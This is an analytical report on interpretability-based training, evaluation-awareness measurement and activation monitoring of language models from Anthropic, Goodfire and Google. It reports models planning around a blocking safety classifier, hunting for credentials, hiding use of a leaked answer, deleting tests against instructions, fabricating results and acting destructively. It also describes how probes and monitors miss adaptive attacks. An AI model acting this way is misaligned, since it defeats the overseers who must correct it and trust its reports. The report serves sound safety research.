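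The finished system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but less than half of that reduction came from a change in what the model wrote unaided.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer prevent later false claims | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the claims they address | 13 |

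The 58% reduction also depends on generating 32 candidate responses to each alarm and using the probes to choose the best. The original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the alarms and inline corrections but without the new training. The probes were therefore useful as monitors as well as rewards, and the 10 points are the best estimate of the training's effect on the model when it runs without the probes.

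That smaller improvement seems to be real. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 for the original, so it didn't reduce its false claims just by saying less. Gemini rated the trained model's answers better in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks stayed within about a point of the original, and the tenth, MMLU, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. However, the same kind of Gemini grading produced both the training labels and the final results, so the two could share mistakes, although the researchers checked some of the labels by hand.

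The reward probes also kept working. Their success rate at choosing between candidate responses was essentially the same with the trained model's activations as with the frozen copy's, though the researchers tested this on a single training run. The alarm caught only 56% of the false claims in the trained model's answers when corrections went into the text, and 61% when they didn't.

This result is encouraging, but it is a limited test of the dispute because the score came from a frozen copy of the model. A frozen network that reads a model's text and scores it is close to an ordinary reward model, even if the score comes from a middle layer. Mowshowitz's argument is most worrying when the reward depends on the activations of the model that is learning, and this experiment avoided that during training. The task also favoured honesty because, as the Aether review points out, a model can easily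 state facts it knows and admit ignorance otherwise. Training could therefore find an honest way to earn a high reward. It would be risky to expect the same result on a task where only cheating earns a high reward.

In its web summary of *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point", and it accepts in the paper that further optimisation might change it. Goodfire researchers also acknowledged in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the company's wider set of training methods is immature and probably shouldn't be used on leading models yet. But the company has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability can improve training.

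### Steering during training

A developer can also use internal measurements to change what a model learns from its data, without scoring the model at all. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model that learns from texts in which someone solves maths problems while talking like a pirate. The model gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate. To see both lessons separately, the researchers compared the training update with the features of a sparse autoencoder:

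contribution of feature i = average over tokens of fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, fᵢ is its strength at a token, and g is the gradient in the residual stream at that token. Features for arithmetic had large contributions, and so did features for pirate speech, encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So".

Goodfire reports that removing the pirate direction from the update fails, because the data still reward pirate speech and the model eventually learns it in another way. The company calls its alternative "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that computes the updates).

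Persona vectors offer a simple way to use internal measurements in training. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025, and Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how they work. A researcher describes a character trait in ordinary language. An automated procedure then collects activations with and without the trait, computes the difference between their averages at each layer, and keeps the vector that steers most strongly. Subtracting this vector while the finished model is in use suppresses the trait, for instance when fine-tuning has unintentionally brought it out. In preventative steering, the developer instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

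Adding an unwanted trait's vector to a model's activations during fine-tuning can prevent the model from acquiring that trait. Suppose the activations lie at 1 along the trait direction and would fit the fine-tuning data best at 3. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until the activations reached 3, and the trait would remain in the finished model. If the developer instead adds 2 along that direction throughout training, the activations are already at 3, so the weights don't need to change in that direction to fit the data. When the developer removes the vector after training, the activations return to 1. The model can still learn everything else in the data.

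A penalty on the same direction would push the activations down while the data pushed them towards 3, and training would favour any arrangement that satisfied both. Preventative steering removes this conflict. It also doesn't reward any score, so training doesn't favour a lower reading for its own sake.

The calculation is idealised. A real trait may not lie along one direction, different examples may need different strengths, and the vector may cause some of steering's side effects on refusals and other behaviour. A reading of 1 along the original direction after training would also be weak evidence of success, because the method was built around that direction and the trait could have developed along another. The developer would need to check how the model behaves.

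Nanda reports some success with a related method, concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes unwanted concepts from the activations during training. It appears to help when the model has another acceptable way to fit the data. Much the same condition applies to rewards from probes, which suggests that the alternatives a task allows the model matter as much as how the developer uses the readout.

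### From direct optimisation to choosing a checkpoint

These uses put very different amounts of pressure on a measurement. The table lists them from most pressure to least, assuming the developer does each only once unless stated otherwise.

| Use of the readout | What training or selection receives from it |
|---|---|
| Score in the loss, with regular retraining of the probe | A direction for changing the activations, updated as they change |
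| Score in the loss, with a fixed probe | A direction for changing the activations |
| Score in the reward | One number for each answer the model writes |
| Filtering training data | A decision to keep or drop each example |
| Choosing between checkpoints | One choice among finished models |

Preventative steering has no obvious place in this order because it uses a direction without optimising a score.

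When a developer uses an internal readout to filter training data, the readout is applied before training begins, so the model is not rewarded for a low reading. However, the harmful examples left in the data are the ones the readout missed. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 harmful examples and the readout finds 800. If the model learns something harmful from the other 200, the same readout may well miss that too. Filtering therefore improves the data, but the remaining faults are harder to detect with the same readout, and the developer needs a different tool to check the result.

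Filtering training data can still be a sensible use of internal measurements because it addresses the cause of a behaviour. Ai2 (2026), a research institute that publishes its models' training materials, describes how Goodfire used those materials to trace unwanted behaviour to preference training. Preference data that improve a model overall can weaken a safeguard in a particular context, and a developer who knows which examples are responsible can remove them.

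Choosing between checkpoints puts the least pressure on a readout. A choice among eight checkpoints passes on at most three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3), whereas reinforcement learning uses a new score for every answer over hundreds of steps. The choice also can't create a fault that none of the eight already had. Goodhart's law still applies, since part of the best-scoring checkpoint's lead is probably due to error. If the developer resumes training from the chosen checkpoint and repeats the selection a hundred times, the total could reach 300 bits, and the process would begin to resemble training on the readout.

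There is little direct evidence about using internal measurements to select among a language model's outputs. The closest evidence comes from robotics, where *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* used sparse autoencoder features to choose between candidate movements without any training. The chosen movements scored much better on the internal measure than random ones, but the robot was no more successful at its tasks. The features seem to have predicted success poorly from the start, and the improving score made this easy to overlook.

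Goodfire proposes protecting evaluation by using fast readouts in training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for testing. It acknowledges in its essay that the most successful tools so far share assumptions about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent the two sets can be. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* expresses doubt that choosing which parts of an update to apply avoids Mowshowitz's objection, though its author is unsure. The answer depends on whether training on one readout also degrades the others. The Aether group is studying those correlations, and until someone has measured them for a particular pair of tools, a developer who trains on one can't assume that the other is still independent.

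## Internal measurements in developers' pre-release assessments

Developers usually publish the results of their pre-release tests in a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's system cards are the main public source of evidence from reading and steering the internals of commercial models. The evidence about OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in earlier sections came from the models' written reasoning instead.

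Nobody planted a flaw in these models, so the findings are more relevant to real risks than those from an auditing game. They are also harder to check, because there is no known flaw to compare them with.

### First uses in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6

Anthropic suppressed directions for evaluation awareness when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025, and did the same with Opus 4.6 early in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes the usual result of this suppression as a modest increase in some kinds of misaligned behaviour. In the Opus 4.6 assessment, Anthropic said it was experimenting with sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs (maps of which features contributed to an output) and activation oracles, its name at the time for the verbalizer.

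These tools helped explain odd behaviour that ordinary tests had already found. Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output. In one test, researchers gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. Anyone reading only the transcript could have taken this for deception. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and they mentioned deception only at the token where it gave the wrong report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to mislead anyone. An attribution graph confirmed that the earlier calculation influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The graph doesn't rule out a plan to deceive,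 and the verbalizer's text is the only evidence on that question.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for unverbalized awareness in 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. The rate, measured by the same 50-token rule as before, was above 5% on ten of them. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. Stated awareness was above 5% only in the blackmail scenario.

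They chose 5% because, in real use, the method flagged two of 50 internal coding transcripts (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate of 6% or 7% on a benchmark means little by itself. The 26% rate on SWE-bench Verified is more convincing.

The researchers could not observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so they changed things that should affect that belief and checked whether the readings changed too. They steered Opus 4.6 towards and away from evaluation awareness on six evaluations, and the readings rose and fell as expected on all of them, even on exam questions where the model never mentioned a test. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For instance, a chemistry exam question became a message from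 someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The readings fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The realism edits are better evidence than the steering. The researchers added the steering vectors at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer's descriptions might have changed even if the model's belief had not. Rewriting the prompt doesn't directly alter the activations.

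### How often Mythos Preview recognised a test

Anthropic described Mythos Preview in April 2026 as its best-aligned model by essentially every measure it had. The company gave the model only to a small group of partners for cyber defence, mainly because of the model's hacking abilities. Most of the behavioural evidence came from an automated audit, in which Claude models invent scenarios, play the users and grade what Mythos Preview does.

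Anthropic first removed transcripts from audit scenarios in which the model is explicitly told that it is being tested. Researchers then ran the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns, on a token where the model often stores information about its upcoming answer. They found no sign of evaluation awareness in 83.0% of turns and ambiguous signs in 9.4%. The remaining 7.6% showed awareness, which the model usually didn't put into words.

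Unverbalized awareness appeared at some point in 28.7% of conversations, which is quite different from the result for individual turns. Most complete investigations, which can include several conversations, also contained it, though in some of these the investigator had talked openly about evaluation towards the end. None of these figures can be compared directly with the rates for Opus 4.6, which were based on 50 random tokens per transcript.

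For comparison, the researchers ran the same method on 465 internal coding sessions with about 2,700 turns. Seven turns, or about 0.3%, showed latent awareness, and the model never mentioned a test. Those turns came from at most seven sessions, or about 1.5% of the total. Latent awareness was therefore much less common in real use than in the audits, whether counted by turn or by session.

Audits and coding sessions also differ in subject matter. In one audit scenario, the model worked for an illegal online market and a customer tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and reasoned about nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer's output was "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". Requests like this are common in safety tests and rare in ordinary coding, so the verbalizer could have produced that phrase from the topic alone. Anthropic accepts that high-stakes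 real conversations might produce more false readings. The work on Opus 4.6 partly answers this objection, because its comparison group also included real traffic that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempted jailbreaks, and the readings on real traffic were low there too.

As a second measure, the researchers built a probe from matched prompts that did or didn't announce a test, but found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer. At least one of the two must therefore be a poor measure of evaluation awareness, and nobody can tell which without knowing when the model was actually aware of being evaluated.

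Anthropic had more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged, and published four of them, including the uranium case. But the two methods would sometimes flag the same turn even if their results were independent. Suppose an audit has 10,000 turns, the verbalizer flags 7% of them, and the researchers take the top 5% of probe scores. Chance alone would then produce about 35 turns with both flags (10,000 × 0.07 × 0.05). The four examples are useful illustrations, but readers would need the total number of overlaps to judge whether the methods agree more often than chance would predict.

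### Suppressing awareness in Mythos Preview

Awareness matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic noticed no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that produced the most awareness, such as shutdown threats, and the other scenarios. This is mildly reassuring, but the scenarios also differ in how strongly they encourage misbehavior.

To test the effect more directly, Anthropic steered an earlier version of the model. Researchers made three vectors from matched pairs of prompts. One contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, another contrasted monitored with unmonitored outputs, and the third concerned agents that behave differently when someone is watching. They built control vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to alignment, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

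They subtracted one vector at a time at every layer and every token. They used a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average length of an activation in the middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength they could use before odd or garbled answers became noticeable. They then repeated the behavioural audit.

Suppressing awareness reduced how often the model mentioned being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The largest increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model, and cooperation with harmful system prompts also rose somewhat. Scores for deceiving users rose slightly, but only because graders gave marginally higher ratings, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Power-seeking and self-preservation barely changed. Some of the awareness vectors had smaller effects than others. The control vectors had modest effects or none distinguishable from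 noise.

Two explanations fit this pattern. The more obvious is that the model refuses harmful requests more often when it suspects a test. The other, from the open-model experiments, is that such vectors make a model less suspicious of its users. That would affect refusals of misuse more than power-seeking or self-preservation, which start with the model itself. Vectors about trains can show that steering in general doesn't cause the increase, but they can't distinguish between the two explanations because they involve neither tests nor suspicion of users. A vector built to reduce suspicion of users without mentioning tests would have been a more informative control.

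The small effect on deception and power-seeking is encouraging, especially since the drop in stated awareness shows that the vectors affected the model. But it is weak evidence that the model lacks these tendencies, because later layers can offset part of an intervention and the audit may not have given the model enough reason to deceive.

Anthropic also points out that the steered model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. If anything, that comparison favours the older models, which may also have behaved better when they recognised a test, so steering all three would have been fairer.

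### Reading misconduct during training

Reinforcement learning produces far more transcripts than people can read. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. At intervals, researchers sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which one of these features reached the top 1% of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

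Flagging transcripts with these features is a good way to find examples of misconduct, but it can't measure how common misconduct is. If the training transcripts resemble the reference set, each feature will flag about 1% of them, whether or not they contain misconduct.

In one flagged case, the model was asked to change some code by deleting files, but a bug had left it without a tool to delete them. It emptied the files instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The solution was valid, so a grader that checked only the code would have rewarded it. Anthropic worried that rewarding such solutions could teach the model to override restrictions that it represents as morally binding. It fixed some of the problems it found this way but never used feature activations directly as a training signal, so the readouts could affect later versions of the model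 through developers' decisions but not through the reward.

The researchers also studied misconduct from training and from internal use with both the autoencoder and the verbalizer. The table shows four cases.

| What the model did | Autoencoder features | Verbalizer descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Searched another program's memory for login credentials | Security risks, unsafe code, persisting after failure | Extracting secrets, a risky long shot |
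| Planned a way around a safety classifier that had blocked its script | Policy violation, secrecy, evasion | The task legitimately needs this |
| Saw a forbidden answer by accident, used it and hid the fact | Cheating, avoiding suspicion | A need to avoid looking as if it knew |
| Deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify tests | Knowing rule-breaking, but nothing about grading | Repeated worry about how a grader would react |

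The safety-classifier case shows how much the conclusion can depend on the instrument. The features alone suggest that the model knows it is doing wrong, while the verbalizer's output suggests that it considers the workaround proper. Anthropic reconciles the two by interpreting the features as a sign that the model is getting around a check, not that it believes doing so is wrong. For the deleted test, Anthropic trusts the verbalizer, whose output mentioned grading on about 10% of tokens, and suspects that its autoencoder was too small to have learned a feature for graders. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the results, and if each disagreement gets its own explanation, it is hard to show that either instrument is wrong.

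In the case of the forbidden answer, the written reasoning alone was incriminating. The model had found the exact value through a search that was accidentally too broad, then widened its margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". The features provided evidence that the text could not. No suspicious features were active when the model wrote the search, which supports its claim that the leak was an accident, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared.

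Anthropic found such cover-ups only rarely, and only in earlier versions of the model. A company has little to gain from publishing findings like these, so they are more credible than its reassurances. But we can't tell from them how many cover-ups the monitoring missed.

### Steering destructive behaviour

Anthropic tested whether such representations influence behaviour using real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. Researchers cut each session off just before the destructive step, then steered the representations in an early version of the model as it continued the session.

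Vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, and traits such as caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect. The researchers suspect that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and think about the risks.

The developers also checked sessions without steering. On average, positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought, and negative and cautious ones were less active. Having both kinds of evidence makes the finding one of the better supported in the assessment, because steering alone might have produced the effect by pushing the model into an unnatural state, and the correlation alone might have had another cause.

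Another experiment shows that strengthening a feature linked to misconduct does not always increase the misconduct. In the credentials case, the researchers varied the strength of the feature for unsafe and risky code. Weakening it stopped the search for credentials because the idea no longer arose, and the model did the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the search, because the model often declared the task unsafe and refused. In some other cases, moderate strengthening made the misconduct more common and stronger steering made it rarer. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it, and that disapproval dominates at high strength.

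An evaluator who tried only one steering strength could therefore have concluded that the feature causes misconduct, prevents it or has no effect. The researchers reported results for evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview at a single strength, in one direction. They had tried a range of strengths on Opus 4.6, and the awareness readings fell steadily as they steered harder, but behaviour may not change as steadily as the readings.

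### Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5

Anthropic kept using internal readouts to assess its next models. It reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internals indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. The model also showed significant awareness of tests and graders, which it did not always verbalize. Its written reasoning was denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, which makes readouts more valuable as a second source of evidence.

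Behavioural comparisons between models are difficult to interpret without an internal measurement of whether each model recognises that it is being tested. Sonnet 5, for example, did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most of the alignment measures Anthropic reported, but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. Steering Mythos Preview against awareness of being tested had made it cooperate more with such prompts, so a small difference between two models could come from their values or from how often each one recognises a test.

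Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, found no new concerning alignment properties. By then, the company had adopted an automated method for examining its models' internals, which it used again in September.

### An AI investigator with a verbalizer

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes the method. A Claude model reads a transcript and uses the verbalizer to look for places where the tested model's internals differ from what it wrote or go beyond its visible behaviour. Claude then sorts the findings into patterns, and people review them. For Mythos 5.1, this produced ten patterns, including leaving out a caveat that the model considered important, acting as if the user had approved something they hadn't, and deciding on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it.

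In one of the two published examples, the model made up a result. A user asked for a better computer opponent for a browser game, in a chat where the model could not run code. The model wrote two versions and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". Anyone who knew which tools it had could tell from the transcript that this was false. According to the verbalizer's descriptions, the model "never actually ran it in the session" and was inventing a story, which suggests that it knowingly fabricated the result rather than misremembered. Reading internals could add most by distinguishing these two faults, because they may need different remedies.

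In the other example, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. It handled this well, encouraging the user to rely on friends and a therapist. The verbalizer's output repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise, though neither side had mentioned grading. The model may have behaved well because it was treating the conversation as a test, but it might equally have behaved that way with a real person. Anthropic didn't report steering the model to find out.

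In two of the patterns, the model seemed to recognise that a scenario was fake and then complied with a harmful request or took an unauthorised action. A black-box evaluator would count these as ordinary failures and might overestimate the danger, since the model might have refused if it had thought the situation was real. This is the reverse of the usual worry that evaluation awareness makes a model look safer than it is. The same behaviour could still cause harm if a model mistook a real situation for a fake one. Anthropic also tests for this, and found that Mythos 5.1 caused harm under that mistaken belief much less often than Mythos 5.

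Because the investigator worked on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, the results can help explain known misconduct but can't show how common any pattern is. They are also unlikely to reveal a model that behaves well for bad reasons, because its transcripts would rarely be flagged. The Mythos Preview monitoring instead used features to select transcripts by the model's internals, regardless of how the behaviour looked. Running the investigator on a random sample of unflagged transcripts would partly address these limits.

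Claude models also did much of the judging. In a separate test, Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to grade bad transcripts, telling it that either Claude or another company's model had written them. It was more lenient by 0.1 points out of 10 when told Claude had written them. That difference alone is too small to change many verdicts, but an investigator could also share the audited model's blind spots, which this test would not detect.

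Anthropic used only the model's outputs to check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It checked 500 transcripts from tests of biological and chemical weapons knowledge and 300 from hacking tests, and found no sign of sandbagging. In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, reading transcripts had been a poor way to detect sandbagging, and fine-tuning did much better. Mythos 5.1 was better than most earlier Claude models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that its reasoning is harder to monitor.

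### A higher score for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the newest of these models on November 9. Three days later, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examined what the company had disclosed about test awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools had again reviewed transcripts from the behavioural audit, and a judge had scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the tools' readouts linked test awareness to a concrete choice the model made.

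| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Awareness without any visible influence on the model's choices scores at most 5, so the share of transcripts with some awareness could be higher than the table suggests. The increase may also partly reflect the tools. The verbalizer is built from a Claude model, and a better verbalizer could detect more awareness in a model that hadn't changed.

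cheema mainly objects that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, in either direction or size. The scores may seem to provide one, because they require a connection to a choice. But the judge infers that connection from descriptions of activations. If a model recognises a test and refuses to help build a weapon, the descriptions may well link the two, even if the model would have refused a real user just the same.

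A rough calculation shows how far test awareness could lower a measured misbehaviour rate. Suppose the model misbehaves in 3% of audit transcripts, awareness shapes its choices in 43% of them, and it never misbehaves in those. All the misbehaviour then falls in the other 57%, where the rate is 3/57, or about 5.3%. If the model would have misbehaved at that rate throughout without the awareness, its true rate would also be 5.3%, less than twice the measured one. The error would be larger if the model recognises tests mostly in the scenarios where it is otherwise most likely to misbehave. The measured rate could also be too high if awareness sometimes makes the model fail on purpose, as it seems to have done in Mythos 5.1. The percentage of aware transcripts can't narrow this range of possible true rates, but steering or more realistic scenarios could.

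It is also unclear what score would have delayed the release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic collects data and then decides whether the new model has crossed a threshold, which makes its marginal judgements about its risk categories "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions turn out well, and tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment remains low. Still, a measurement can constrain a release only if the developer has said in advance which result would count against releasing the model.

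### Early snapshots and outside checks

Many of these results come from unreleased versions of the models. Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview, and all the activations in the white-box analysis of Mythos 5.1 came from an early snapshot. Studying an early version gives developers time to fix the problems they find, but if they succeed, the published evidence describes a model that differs from the one they released.

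A model can change substantially during later training. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with the raw pretrained model on transcripts of misconduct and found that cheating on tasks and overeager actions had increased most, while concealment and destructive actions had decreased modestly. The effect of steering with a given feature also often changed during this training. Heidari and colleagues found that the direction for evaluation awareness stayed almost constant during fine-tuning in two small models. That may be true of other models too, but the direction's effect on behaviour could still change. Repeating the main steering experiment on the final version of each model would show whether it had.

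A model can behave differently in research tests than it does for customers. In one experiment with Opus 4.6, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description and made a steering vector from the difference between the original and edited descriptions. Steering with this vector produced many more odd numbers than steering with a random one, which is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and on how the researchers sampled the answers, and they could not reproduce it through the interface that customers use.

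Outside evaluators have had much less access. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research. It had ten business days of access through an interface that showed the model's written reasoning, and it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR (2026) later worked with an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 through the same kind of interface. Both times, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it. METR needed the activations less because it was studying capabilities, but it could not have repeated any of the readouts or steering experiments with the access it had.

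Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code, along with trained verbalizers for several open models. Other researchers can use these to test how often the method produces made-up content and whether it detects awareness in models whose training they control. They would need access to Mythos 5.2's activations to check a reading from that model.

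## Monitors, steering and incident investigations in deployed systems

Anthropic also reads its models' activations after release. In the December 2026 update on the interpretability team's priorities, Lindsey reports that the company now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

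Lindsey expects black-box monitoring to weaken because newer models can do more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Weaker black-box monitoring would increase the need for internal monitors without improving their accuracy.

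Computing time also limits what a developer can monitor. Verbalizers are too slow to run on everything customers send, but a probe needs only a small calculation on activations the model has already computed.

### Probes for hacking requests

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google runs in its public Gemini models. The probes read only the prompt, so they can detect harmful requests but not misbehaviour by the model. Security experts labelled the short prompts, which let the researchers count errors directly.

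The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average:

s = (1/n) × (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ)

Here xⱼ is the activation at token j, w is the probe's direction and n is the number of tokens. Averaging over all tokens works badly on long prompts. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and the user pastes in 899,900 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each. The average is −0.9993, almost the same as for the code alone. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and reports the highest of these averages, so a single suspicious passage is enough to raise the score.

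Taking the highest score causes a different problem, because a longer prompt gives harmless text more chances to score highly. One probe of this type caught every attack hidden in a long prompt but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe. The table compares the selected probe with two simpler probes and with two Gemini models that read and classify the text. All figures are percentages.

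| Detector | False alarms, ordinary requests | False alarms, harmless security questions | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading text | 0.3 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading text | 0.2 | 6.7 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 33.9 |
| Probe, average of all tokens | 1.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 |
| Probe, learned token weights | 0.3 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 43.4 |
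| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 0.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 |

Kramár and colleagues trained the selected probe only on short prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. To compare the detectors overall, they used a weighted error that counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The selected probe's weighted error was 2.64%, slightly worse than Flash's 2.04%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

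Even a 0.7% false alarm rate would produce 7,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. The researchers therefore used the probe for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, and one combination beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. These comparisons have large uncertainties.

The selected probe's performance on unfamiliar inputs was uneven. It missed 2.4% of attacks that used a list of existing jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised attacks inside stories, the probe missed about twice as many as Flash did. It also missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't do much to stop attackers who adapt. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, cites work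 by Bailey and colleagues in which attacks reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though only with access to the probe or control over the model's training.

For detecting misuse, reading activations mainly saves money, since the harmful request is already in the prompt and a text classifier can find it there. Text-based monitoring can be cheap too. In Zhang, Xia and colleagues' *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026), a short instruction after each answer asks Claude to assess the safety of the conversation, which adds little cost because Claude has already processed the text. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which can also make mistakes. Self-assessment has uncovered large-scale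 misuse that other methods missed, but it would be a weak safeguard if the model itself were misbehaving.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's own agents in internal traffic. Activation probes are the first layer, followed by a model-based reviewer and then investigating agents. People respond to the findings.

### Probes for cheating agents

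Cheating by an agent is harder to detect than a harmful request, because the agent may not write down that it is cheating. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks. Goodfire uses the term broadly, with typical examples including a model recognising that it is in an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, or copying a solution from memory when told to solve the problem itself. A model can reason about hidden tests without cheating on them, so these figures don't measure how often the models stole answers.

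The researchers found a direction for reward hacking by subtracting average activations on simple, synthetic code examples. They looked for internet text in which the direction was strongest. One passage described manufacturers designing processors to be fast only during speed tests, and another described a neural network that cheated by hiding information in an image. These passages have little in common with the code examples, which suggests that the direction represents gaming a measure in general. However, both passages only describe cheating, and a monitor needs to detect when a model is actually doing it. Anthropic had to discard transcripts in which Mythos Preview was merely reading about deception, and a probe for reward hacking could raise similar false alarms.

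According to Goodfire, the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss. Goodfire suggests using the alarms to pause runs and to repair tasks that encourage cheating. If this reduces cheating, a smaller share of the alarms will be correct. Suppose a probe catches 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. When 700 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, it raises 630 correct alarms and 30 false ones, so 95% of its alarms are correct. If repairs cut the number of cheating runs to 10 in 1,000, it raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only 8% are correct. The probe's error rates haven't changed, but each alarm now needs a second check.

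### Steering in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it might steer a released model without telling the user. The first system card for Claude Fable 5 described safeguards limiting requests about developing leading language models, such as help with building training infrastructure or designing AI chips. The safeguards would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026) and would make the model less effective through methods such as changing the prompt, adding steering vectors or fine-tuning a small number of extra parameters. For restricted requests about biology or cybersecurity, Fable 5 instead openly switched the user to a less powerful model.

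Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It also reported the critics' objection that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Anthropic argued that using Claude to build competing models already broke its terms of service, and that the limits avoided helping the people most willing to break those terms.

Anthropic changed its approach within days. Its revised card describes a safeguard that switches the request to an Opus model, and the company told Fortune that it would make the limits visible. The revision also removed a footnote on the alignment properties of models with the earlier safeguards, because the footnote no longer applied.

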